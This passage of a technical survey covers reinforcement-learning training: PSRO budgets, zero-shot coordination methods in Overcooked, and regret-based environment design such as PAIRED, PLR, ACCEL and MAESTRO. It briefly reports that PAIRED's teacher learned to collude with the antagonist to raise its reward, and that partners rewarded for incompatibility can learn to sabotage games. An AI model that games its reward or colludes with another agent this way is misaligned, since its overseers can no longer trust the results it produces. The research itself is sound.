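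A trainer who cares about play after deviations should choose the training mixture and the deployment mixture separately. The training mixture determines which mistakes the responses are trained against. It should reserve a fixed share of games, perhaps 5%, for the random policy and other early policies, so that their share does not shrink as the population grows. The deployment mixture can come from another solution of the same table, one that assumes the opponent occasionally uses each of its stored policies. This breaks ties like the one in the Stop/Continue game and requires no further training. A trainer with a tree-form meta-game should also use a refined solution for deployment, since refining only the training target mainly affects how fast PSRO converges.

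Each response needs enough training to find most of the available gain. McAleer and colleagues tested Anytime PSRO with deep learning by training each response for 100,000 games in Leduc and 1.5 million steps in 13-card Goofspiel. For Self-Play PSRO with tables instead of networks, the best settings found in Leduc used about 800,000 games per round. A trainer can calibrate the budget on a small game where best responses can be computed exactly, or keep training until the response's winnings level off. Starting each response from an earlier policy avoids relearning the basics but may make the population less varied.

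The budget must also include the games played to fill in the meta-game's payoff table. Published comparisons often leave these out. The Leduc tests used 3,000 games per entry. When two players go from 20 to 21 policies each, the 41 new entries take 123,000 games, compared with 200,000 for training both responses. Anytime PSRO avoids these games because it doesn't need the full table.

The usual rule is to stop when neither response gains more than a set amount. The 2025 bargaining experiments used a threshold of 0.1 and a limit of 30 rounds. A learned response may miss a gain that exists, so before stopping, the trainer should check with several responses trained for longer, as in victim-play. If a run of ordinary PSRO has to end early, the trainer should deploy the least exploitable mixture found so far, which may not be the last.

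This rule cannot detect gains that training missed, so the trainer should also test the final mixture with forced deviations. If the mixture plays badly in the resulting states, the trainer can start some of the next response's training games there, since further rounds of the same procedure may never reach them.

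## Training with diverse partners for cooperative tasks

In policy-space response oracles, a new policy joins the population because it earns more at the other player's expense. In a cooperative game all players receive the same reward, so nobody gains by exposing an agent's weakness. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that this makes self-play less varied. Competing agents keep putting each other in new situations, whereas two cooperating agents stop exploring once neither can improve their joint strategy on its own.

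A new partner may have learned a different but equally good way to do the task. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents that meet head-on and can pass each other on either side. An agent that always passes on the left will bump into one that always passes on the right. Neither has made a mistake, but both are now in a position they never encountered in training.

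Zero-shot coordination means playing with partners an agent has never trained with. One of the most popular games for studying it is Overcooked, the soup-cooking game that Knott and colleagues used in their tests. Two cooks load pots, fetch dishes and deliver soup, and both get the same reward, often 20 points per soup. There are five standard kitchens. In Cramped Room, each cook can do every job. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, so they have to pass things across it. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the cooks walk around a central block and get in each other's way if they choose opposite directions. In Asymmetric Advantages, unfamiliar agents have few problems working together.

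### Unfamiliar states and incompatible habits

An agent can fail with a new partner because it hasn't practiced in the states the two of them reach, or because their habits are incompatible. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates the first cause with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always guess the animal correctly. A Bob trained through self-play learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used and failed with other Alices. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with all of them.

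To see how much this matters in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten from varied starting states. For the second group, they let all ten agents play each other, stored every tenth state, and started self-play games from those states. They refreshed the store ten times during training. No agent ever trained with another, and both groups had the same number of training steps. The table shows average scores:

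| Kitchen | Ordinary, with own copy | Ordinary, with other agents | Varied starts, with own copy | Varied starts, with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Training from varied starting states more than doubled the score with other agents in two kitchens, so lack of practice was a large part of the problem. But a gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring. The stored states came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners, so the trained agents could still play poorly with agents from outside that group. Gessler and colleagues built a new version of the game with hidden information, where covering more states is not enough because the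 cooks have to communicate through their actions.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Most methods vary the partners instead, in two stages. They first build a population of partners, then train one agent to work with all of them. Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced, does this as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random initial network. Save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
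2. Freeze these 96 policies and train a new agent with them, drawing partners at random.

Partners from separate runs have different habits, and partners from different checkpoints have different levels of skill. A half-trained agent can stand in for a clumsy person, and it requires no extra training because self-play already passes through that stage. The partners have to stay frozen, since otherwise they would adapt to the new agent and all of them would end up playing the same way.

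Strouse and colleagues tested the role of checkpoints by removing them. The table shows the average number of soups per game over the five kitchens:

| Test partner | All checkpoints | Final policies only | Final policies with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unseen self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

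The last row, which tests untrained partners, is an easy test for the full method because a third of its training partners were also untrained. The first row is better evidence because it tests partners that imitate people, and the training population had none. Varying the network designs helped only when the training population didn't include checkpoints.

### Partners that differ only on paper

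Separate runs do not always produce different habits. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) therefore rewards partners for the entropy of the population's average policy. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, split this bonus into two parts:

entropy of the average policy = average entropy of each partner + disagreement between partners.

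Only the second part measures how much the partners differ. Suppose two partners reach a fork. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, the average policy is 50/50 and its entropy is 0.69. If both toss a coin to choose, the average policy and the bonus are the same as before, even though the two partners have identical policies.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement term alone. Disagreement averaged 0.336 across the five kitchens for a maximum-entropy population and 0.309 for a Fictitious Co-Play population. But in Forced Coordination, the two most similar maximum-entropy partners had a disagreement of only 0.005, so they were nearly identical.

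The second stage of the maximum-entropy method trains the agent more often with partners it does badly with. With four partners and the usual setting, the worst partner gets 40% of the games and the best gets 10%. Weak partners therefore get more games, which gives the agent the practice it needs with clumsy play. Similar sampling in a competitive league neglects weak opponents, because the agent beats them.

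Partners that move differently may still do the same jobs. Teiletche and colleagues found that self-play pairs in Overcooked spent about 80% of their recorded actions fetching onions and putting them in the pot, and almost never served soup. An agent trained with such partners never put an onion in the pot when tested with new partners, whether or not the training partners included checkpoints. However, the training partners were weak and came from four runs, compared with the 32 that Strouse and colleagues used.

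### Partners that sabotage the game

A trainer can also reward each new partner for working badly with the existing ones. The danger is that it may learn to ruin the game whenever it meets an unfamiliar partner, which teaches the agent nothing useful. A method called CoMeDi guards against this with a third term. As Teiletche and colleagues describe it, each new partner maximises

reward with its own copy − 0.25 × reward with the most compatible existing partner + mixed-play reward.

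A mixed-play game begins with the new partner and the existing one playing together. At a random moment, the new partner takes over both cooks, and only the reward after that counts. If it has left the kitchen in a bad state before the switch, it lowers its own score. Mixed play also gives the new partner practice continuing from states that another agent's habits produced.

### Writing partners with a language model

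Teiletche and colleagues' method, PopGen, avoids the problem of measuring differences in movement by starting from descriptions. A language model proposes many ways to play, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot, and selects the best. It then writes a program for each one and revises it based on how it plays. The same model judged that the programs followed their descriptions in 66% of test games on average, compared with 43% for partners trained with reward functions that the model wrote.

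To study population size, they trained Overcooked agents with one, two, three, four, six or eight different programs, keeping total training fixed. They measured diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of the descriptions. Diversity rose from 0 with one program to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. Average reward with unseen partners rose by 34% when they added the fourth program and changed little after that.

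The effect on the worst case was clearer. With one or two programs, every agent scored about zero with at least one of four unseen partners. With three or more, the average worst-case reward was as high as 39. A larger population is more likely to include a partner similar to a given unseen one, so the agent is less likely to meet a partner that leaves it jobs it has never had to do.

In the main comparison, the populations had four partners each, except that Fictitious Co-Play had twelve:

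| Training population | Average reward | Reward with the worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 121 | 31 |
| CoMeDi | 86 | 11 |
| Self-play, final policies | 63 | 0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 41 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy | 34 | 2 |

PopGen's worst-case result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 45 over five runs. CoMeDi did better with the two unseen partners that only fetched dishes or served soup. No people took part, and all four unseen partners were short programs with fixed roles, which may favour an agent trained with other short programs.

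### State blocking

Another way to get different behaviour is to make parts of the game unattractive. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a single partner policy that receives a "blocked" state as an input and pays a penalty for coming near it:

penalty = α / (distance to the blocked state + a small constant).

A partner that has to avoid part of its usual route might walk around the counter in the other direction. Changing which state the partner must avoid changes its habits, so the trainer does not need a stored population of partners. The main agent plays half its games with copies of itself and half with these partners. It receives the ordinary reward and does not know which state the partner is avoiding.

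Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, would make the partner useless. The program therefore estimates the value lost by blocking each state and chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−β × value lost). It raises β from 0 to 1 during training, so all blocks are equally likely at first and damaging ones become rare. Partners also make some random moves, or trembles.

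The largest gain came in a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal, which allows 24 possible assignments. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs. With agents from other runs, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 and those trained with state blocking scored 957.

In the Counter Circuit kitchen, agents trained with state blocking scored 168 when paired with agents from other runs. Removing the blocked partners from training lowered the score to 38, and removing the agent's own copies lowered it to 69. Blocking one state at a time worked best in most kitchens. Kang and colleagues tuned the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, which probably inflates the results a little.

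### Varying the kitchens instead of the partners

Jha and colleagues argue that the environment should vary. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains one agent by self-play in a different kitchen each game. A generator takes the walls of a standard kitchen, places the pots, ingredients, plates, serving points and cooks at random, and ensures that the cooks can still make soup. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens and samples them at random, whereas regret-based generators favour levels that the agent handles badly.

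In a fixed kitchen, an agent can memorise a route that works only if its partner follows a matching one. When the pots and onions are in different places each game, the agent can't rely on a memorised route and has to respond to where they are. It also needs memory; in a simple test game, a network without memory never achieved a positive reward.

Jha and colleagues kept the five standard kitchens out of their agents' training and gave every method 3 billion steps. When paired with partners from other runs, their agents did better on average across those kitchens than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in them. They also did better than E3T, a method in which the partner makes some random moves and the agent learns to predict what the partner will do. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

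Kang and colleagues' results are less favourable. These are the average scores with agents from other runs:

| Kitchen | Cross-Environment Cooperation | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 52 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 175 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 219 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 81 | 140 | 160 |

Fictitious Co-Play and state blocking trained agents in the same kitchens used for testing, while Cross-Environment Cooperation normally excludes those kitchens from training. A trainer who knows the kitchen in advance therefore has good reason to vary the partners there, but training for unknown kitchens requires varied environments.

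### Varying both

Jha and colleagues added E3T's noisy partners to generated kitchens, and the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suggest that the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues later successfully combined diverse partners with generated environments in a method called Cross Environment Co-Play. It first trains six partners separately by self-play in generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late checkpoints of each. It then trains a new agent with these frozen partners, again in generated kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends on what the partner does, so the network has to keep track of the partner's behaviour. Removing the prediction task clearly reduced performance with unfamiliar agents.

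The first test of the combined method was a foraging game in which two agents have to stand on the same one of two goals. With new goal positions and a new partner, Cross-Environment Cooperation earned about half as much as the combined method. Varying the environment had not prevented its agents from forming incompatible habits. In Overcooked, the combined method outscored every method it was compared with, in the standard kitchens and in 100 new ones. But it trains seven agents for 3 billion steps each, seven times as much training as Cross-Environment Cooperation.

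Studies with human partners also support varying the training, though they disagree about which variation is best:

| Study | People | Kitchens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than self-play and than training with imitations of people, and participants preferred it |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | 2 | Cross-Environment Cooperation scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play and lower than E3T, but got the best ratings |
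| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 5 | State blocking had the highest score in every kitchen and the fewest collisions per soup |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2 | Cross Environment Co-Play had the highest score, and participants found it the most adaptive |

Zhang and colleagues did not test E3T, which had beaten Cross-Environment Cooperation in the earlier study. They also did not test state blocking, and Kang and colleagues did not test Cross Environment Co-Play, so it is unclear which of the two 2026 methods works better with people in a familiar kitchen.

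### Agents that do all the work themselves

Training with clumsy partners can make an agent too cautious. Suppose a team that shares the work makes 10 soups if the partner is skilled, 4 if it is half-trained and 1 if it is untrained, while an agent that works alone makes 6 with any partner. If the three kinds of partner are equally common and the agent cannot tell them apart, sharing averages 5 soups, so the agent learns to work alone. An agent that can recognise how skilled its partner is can share with the skilled one and work alone otherwise, which averages 7.3 soups.

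Jha and colleagues warn that a high score can hide this behaviour. The Forced Coordination kitchen helps expose it, because neither cook can make soup alone. In a harder version of that kitchen, the adaptive agent from Li, Shi and colleagues' *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) scored 28, while an agent trained simply to work with a population scored 70. The adaptive agent scored far higher in two of the other three kitchens. Li, Shi and colleagues suspect that preparing for uncooperative partners made it worse at a task with strict roles.

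An agent can also be too accommodating. In the study by Jha and colleagues, the agent trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation had the fewest collisions with people, partly because it got out of their way even when this meant the team delivered fewer soups. Trainers should therefore track which jobs each cook does as well as how many soups the team delivers.

### Recovering after a partner does something odd

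The scores above are averages over whole games with one unfamiliar partner. They show that an agent can work with partners who have different habits, but not how well it continues after a partner takes a particular odd action. Strouse and colleagues' untrained partners come closer to testing this because they act oddly all the time, but they never return to sensible play. Many training methods, including the one in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), also keep the same partner policy for the whole game.

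Li and colleagues tested how well an agent recovers from a lasting change by replacing its partner halfway through a game. The agent sorts partners into several types and gives each type a weight, which rises when that type predicts the partner's moves well. It then adds a small equal share to every type's weight so that none can fall to zero. Suppose the first partner's moves are twice as likely under type A as under type B. After 100 moves, the ratio of the weights is about 10³⁰ without the equal share, and reversing it after a switch to a type B partner would take another 100 moves. If the equal share keeps B's weight at 1% or more, the reversal takes about seven moves. In the experiment, the agent's reward dropped noticeably after the switch when the equal share was removed.

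A single odd action calls for a different response, because the partner may go straight back to its usual behaviour. The best evidence on this is informal. Gessler and colleagues played with published Overcooked agents in the Cramped Room layout and put plates on several counters. The agents could still have made soup, but some stood in a corner or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down. A trainer can use this as a forced-deviation test by having a partner put plates on the counters and then play normally.

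## Generating training environments automatically

A program that generates kitchens could also have put those plates on the counters, so that the agent practised with them before meeting a partner who leaves them there. But random kitchens, like those in Cross-Environment Cooperation, may rarely contain this situation, so the hard part is choosing kitchens that teach the agent something.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this problem unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. A teacher sets these parameters to produce a level, and a student learns to act in it. The teacher can be a neural network, a search procedure or a random number generator. The parameters may also change during a game. In one experiment,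 the teacher forced deviations on the student by applying extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every time step.

### Random, worst-case and maximum-regret levels

Suppose a student currently gets these returns on three mazes:

| Level | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Long detour to the goal | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
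| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Domain randomisation, in which the teacher picks levels uniformly at random, uses all three levels equally. In a real maze generator, scattered blocks rarely form long corridors, so the student would see few detours. A worst-case teacher picks the level with the lowest return, which is the one with the walled-off goal, where the student learns nothing. A teacher that maximises regret picks the level with the detour.

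Dennis and colleagues trained a hopping robot while a teacher applied forces to it, and they limited those forces for the first 300 rounds of training. Once they removed the limit, a worst-case teacher drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, whereas a regret-based teacher kept the task feasible.

Maximum regret also comes with a theoretical result. If the student and the teacher reach a Nash equilibrium, with regret as the teacher's payoff and the student's loss, then the student's policy π achieves

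min over π of max over θ of [V(π\*, θ) − V(π, θ)],

where θ is a level, π\* is the best policy for that level and V is the average return. This is called a minimax regret policy, because no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret.

If success always yields a much higher return than failure, and some single policy succeeds on every solvable level, then a minimax regret policy also succeeds on every solvable level. For example, suppose success yields a return between 0.8 and 1, and failure between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret of at most 0.2, while one that fails on any solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so it cannot be a minimax regret policy.

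These results assume that training reaches an equilibrium, which may never happen, and that the teacher has access to the best possible return on every level, which is usually unknown. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate that return.

### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues propose PAIRED, which compares the student's performance with a second agent's. They call the student the protagonist and the second agent the antagonist.

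1. The teacher builds a maze by placing the player, the goal and then one block at a time.
2. Both agents play the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist train to increase this number, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

If the maze is impossible, both agents fail and the teacher gets no reward. If the agents get more reward for faster solutions, the teacher gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Once the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the teacher has to build harder ones.

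The test mazes were hand-designed, and no agent had trained on them. PAIRED's protagonists solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a more difficult maze in 18%. Agents trained by a worst-case teacher solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If both agents fail on a solvable maze, the estimated regret is 0 and the teacher gets no reward for proposing it. The teacher can also increase its reward by helping the antagonist, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists PAIRED among its examples of AI systems that learned to collude. In a car-racing game, PAIRED's teacher found simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist, and the protagonist drove badly even on easy tracks.

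### Prioritized Level Replay

Prioritized Level Replay generates levels at random, without a learned teacher, and stores the ones that seem most useful. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed how to give it the same guarantee as PAIRED. In their version, the program decides at random before each game whether to replay a stored level or try a new one. The student plays the level in either case but learns only from replayed ones. The program then scores the level, whether new or replayed, and stores it if the score is high enough.

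Jiang and colleagues used two scores as estimates of regret. Positive value loss looks at how much better the game went, from each step onwards, than the student had predicted. It counts steps where the game went worse as zero, then takes the average. The other score, MaxMC, uses the student's best return so far on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = average over the steps of [R_max − V(s)],

where V(s) is the student's predicted return from state s.

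Positive value loss can be high for a level the student has just solved and zero for one it has just failed. Suppose the student has solved a level once, for a return of 1. In its next attempt it predicts returns of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 at three successive steps, then fails with a return of 0. MaxMC is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.6. Positive value loss, if it compares each prediction with the final result, is 0, because the result was below every prediction. If the student had succeeded, positive value loss would have been 0.6.

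Training on new, random levels teaches the student to favour whatever works on typical levels, at the expense of rare ones. In car racing, the version that trained only on replayed levels used half as much training data as the original, yet did significantly better on 20 tracks copied from Formula 1 circuits. The generator could not have produced these tracks, because it draws each track from at most 12 control points. In mazes, both versions outperformed PAIRED with less than a tenth as much training.

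### ACCEL

Random search becomes less effective as levels get larger, because interesting levels make up a smaller share of the total. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ACCEL, which also edits stored levels. After the student trains on a level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing blocks. The student plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the level if its positive value loss is high. This assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only slightly, so that levels similar to a useful one are likely to be useful too.

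The edits gradually turn empty rooms into complicated mazes. They also produce levels that look the same at the start but differ in the direction of the goal or in which path is blocked, so the student has to explore. On mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, far larger than those in training, ACCEL's students succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for Prioritized Level Replay. In a game where a two-legged robot walks over obstacles, they scored almost three times as high as the next best method. But on a varied set of extremely difficult terrains, they succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 1% for Prioritized Level Replay.

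### Do the scores measure regret?

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the two scores on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation game, chosen to cover success rates evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC did not correlate with whether the student could solve a level sometimes but not always, and correlated slightly with the student's success rate. Positive value loss was somewhat better, but so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the student had already mastered. The researchers suspect that both scores do poorly because the student sees little of its surroundings and so cannot predict its return well.

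They proposed a score called learnability,

learnability = p × (1 − p),

where p is the student's success rate on the level. A level that the student solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores 0. Their method, Sampling For Learnability, typically tests the student on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones. The program then repeats the search.

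To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels and replayed those on which each student did worst, to avoid counting bad luck. In the single-robot game, all methods had similar average success rates, but Sampling For Learnability did better on the worst levels. A teacher that knew which levels were solvable and chose those with the lowest success rates did about as well. This suggests that regret is a sound target and that the usual estimates of it are the problem. The same teacher did poorly when it could also choose unsolvable levels.

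*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the learnability score. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a solvable level on which the student always fails scores 0, the same as an impossible one. This is the score's main weakness, and it matters a great deal for rarely visited states because the score cannot detect a consistent blunder. The method also requires many extra games to measure p, and it applies only where each game is a success or a failure.

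In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) looked for a score that identifies hard levels with fewer games. In their example, a maze contains a locked door and a key. The student can walk around the door in most random mazes and has to fetch the key first in only a few. It most needs to practice on those few, but they seldom produce the unexpected successes that give a level a high positive value loss.

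Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage, instead measures missed chances. If the student's predicted return rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when it picks up the key, then falls to 0.1 after a wrong turn, it has probably wasted a position worth 0.8. The score averages such drops over the game. It improved every method they tried it with, but an impossible level can score highly if the student is overconfident. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero if the student has never solved the level, but this means that consistent blunders again go undetected.

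Another method returns to a learned teacher, but this one builds only the parts of the maze that the student is about to see. The teacher can then learn which part of the maze caused a mistake, whereas PAIRED's teacher gets a single score for the whole maze. This method matched or beat level replay in small mazes and did much better in large ones.

A better score for choosing levels does not help if the student has stopped learning. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained students for two billion steps on Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, Prioritized Level Replay kept prioritizing levels with low learnability. Meanwhile, the student's network weights grew, its predictions ranked good outcomes above bad ones less reliably, and its internal representations became less varied.

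The researchers then limited the size of the network's weights and had it predict a probability for each range of returns instead of a single number. Performance improved with Prioritized Level Replay, ACCEL and Sampling For Learnability, without any change to how these methods chose levels. In the most complex setting, limiting the weights produced most of the gain. When learning stalls, it therefore makes sense to check the student network as well as the method that chooses its levels.

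### Choosing levels and co-players together

With several agents, how hard a level is depends on who else is there. An arena without walls is dangerous against an opponent who attacks head-on, while one full of winding corridors is harder against a defensive opponent. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, illustrate this with a table of the student's regret for three co-players and four levels:

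| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Co-player B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Co-player C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that chooses the level and the co-player separately picks level 3 and co-player C, which have the highest average regret. That pair has a regret of 0.4. A teacher that considers all the pairs picks level 1 with co-player A, which has a regret of 0.6.

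MAESTRO keeps a population of past copies of the student and a separate store of levels for each copy. It most often picks the co-player whose store contains the highest-regret level, and picks each of the others with probability λ/N, where N is the size of the population. With eight co-players and λ = 0.2, the favored co-player gets 82.5% of the games and each of the others gets 2.5%. MAESTRO then either replays one of the chosen co-player's stored levels or tries a new one, and trains the student only on replays. The stored copies never change, so a regret estimate for a co-player and level doesn't become outdated because of the co-player.

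Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on a laser-tag game and a two-car racing game. They compared it with six alternatives, each pairing a way of choosing levels (random or replay) with a way of choosing opponents (self-play, all past versions equally, or prioritized past versions). MAESTRO had the best results overall on 13 human-designed arenas and 21 Formula 1 tracks that none of these agents had trained on. Averaged over four arenas and three tracks, it also beat specialists trained for the same number of updates on only the arena or track being tested.

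The levels MAESTRO chose also changed with the opponents. As stronger copies joined the population, it favoured smaller laser-tag arenas with many walls, where the players met sooner. Level replay without matched opponents also chose dense walls, but did not shrink the arenas as much.

At equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game where both players see everything, a MAESTRO student plays a Nash equilibrium on every level that the teacher still uses. This result doesn't cover levels the teacher has dropped, or off-path states on the levels it still uses.

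### Low returns instead of regret in cooperative games

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adapted MAESTRO to Overcooked. The adapted method selected the pairs of kitchen and partner with the lowest return instead of the highest estimated regret. This worst-case teacher could not select impossible kitchens, because a path-finding program had checked that the cooks could reach everything they needed in all 6,000 training kitchens.

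On five new kitchens, their agent scored higher than agents trained with MAESTRO, level replay or random kitchens when each was paired with a program tuned to act like a person. In a study with 20 people, it scored highest in every kitchen except the hardest, and participants ranked it the most collaborative.

You and colleagues conclude that regret is the wrong objective for cooperation, but their results may instead reflect a poor estimate of regret. They estimated it with positive value loss for MAESTRO, whose store filled with easy kitchens, much as Rutherford and colleagues' findings would predict. You and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the pairs with the lowest return can select some that are too difficult for the agent to learn anything from. They also note that a population of the agent's past copies does not provide very different partners.

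### Levels that minimax regret ignores

Choosing levels by regret can leave most of them untrained, even when regret is measured perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows this with a T-shaped maze in which the student must turn left or right without knowing where the goal is. The student earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. It can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average. A policy given the goal's location would earn 1, so the student's regret is 1 and training cannot reduce it.

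The generator can also produce ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Regret in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so a teacher that maximises regret ends up using only T-mazes. A student that chooses each arm of a T-maze with equal probability and fails every ordinary maze still has a minimax regret policy, because its worst-case regret is 1 and no policy can do better. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

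Once the teacher uses only T-mazes, a wide range of behaviour in ordinary mazes is equally acceptable. This closely resembles the problem with off-path states in a Nash equilibrium. In the Stop/Continue game, every choice by player 2 is a best response once player 1 always stops.

The remedy also resembles an equilibrium refinement. It solves the problem in layers:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels the teacher uses against it, which here are the T-mazes.
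2. Fix the student's behaviour for every sequence of observations that can occur when it follows this policy on those levels.
3. Remove those levels, and minimise the worst regret on the remaining ones by changing only the rest of the student's behaviour.
4. Repeat until every level has been in some layer.

The worst regret over all levels stays at its minimum, and the worst regret on the remaining levels never rises from one layer to the next. The final policy is consistent with a perfect Bayesian policy, which acts optimally given its beliefs about which level it is on. However, in an ordinary maze that at first looks exactly like a T-maze, the student must still act by coin toss until it can tell the two apart.

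Beukman and colleagues tested an approximate version, ReMiDi, against Prioritized Level Replay with exact regret as its score. In one game, the student has to pull the correct one of 64 levers, for a reward of 1 or −1. It can see which lever is correct on some levels but not on others, where the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing on a level with a hidden answer earns an average of −9.7 when 10 is possible, so the regret is 19.7. The worst choice on a level with a visible answer has a regret of only 2. Level replay therefore trained its student almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and the student continued to guess even when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's student did equally well on the levels with hidden answers and always pulled the correct lever when it could see which one it was.

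In the robotics test, some levels asked a simulated robot to walk while disturbances altered its movements, and others asked it to guess an arbitrary action. Afterwards, each robot had to walk without disturbances:

| Robot | Level replay | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain irreducible regret. They note that it has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, partly because inaccurate regret estimates keep the teacher from settling on levels that have it. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier layer, which is easy in small test games but may be impractical elsewhere.

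The refinement covers only situations that can arise while the student follows its own policy in at least one level. If someone forces the student to take a wrong turn it would never take itself, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Which deviations a generated level can produce

A new map does not by itself make an opponent play an unusual move. Suppose a generator changes only the appearance of the Stop/Continue game. A competent player 1 stops on every level, so player 2 never gets to choose between taking 1 and taking 5. A regret-based teacher would not detect this gap, because a level's regret counts only mistakes in states that play reaches, and no policy for player 2 could have earned more than 0 in those games.

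The generator could also set a price that player 1 pays to player 2 for stopping. At a price of 6, player 1 does better by continuing whatever player 2 does, so it continues and player 2 has to choose. If player 2 takes 1, its regret is now 4, which gives the teacher a reason to use this level. If player 2 cannot see the price, its decision looks the same as in the original game, and what it learns applies there directly. If it can see the price, it has to generalise from a price of 6 to the original game's price of 0.

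Changing the rewards in this way works less well for real blunders, such as giving away a queen for nothing, because rewards that make such a move good play may also make the rest of the game very different.

The trainer can also make the starting position a free parameter, as MADRID does when it searches for weaknesses. A level can then begin just after a blunder, so designing environments becomes a way to choose restart positions. Extra forces on a robot's joints cover deviations by the agent itself. To cover deviations by others, the teacher has to choose the co-player as well as the environment, as in MAESTRO, and the population of co-players has to include one that makes the unusual move.

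### Choosing a method and noticing when it fails

The generator's free parameters matter more than the score used to choose levels, because a teacher can only pick levels that the generator can produce. Jiang and colleagues warn that students may not be robust in a target environment that the parameters do not represent well.

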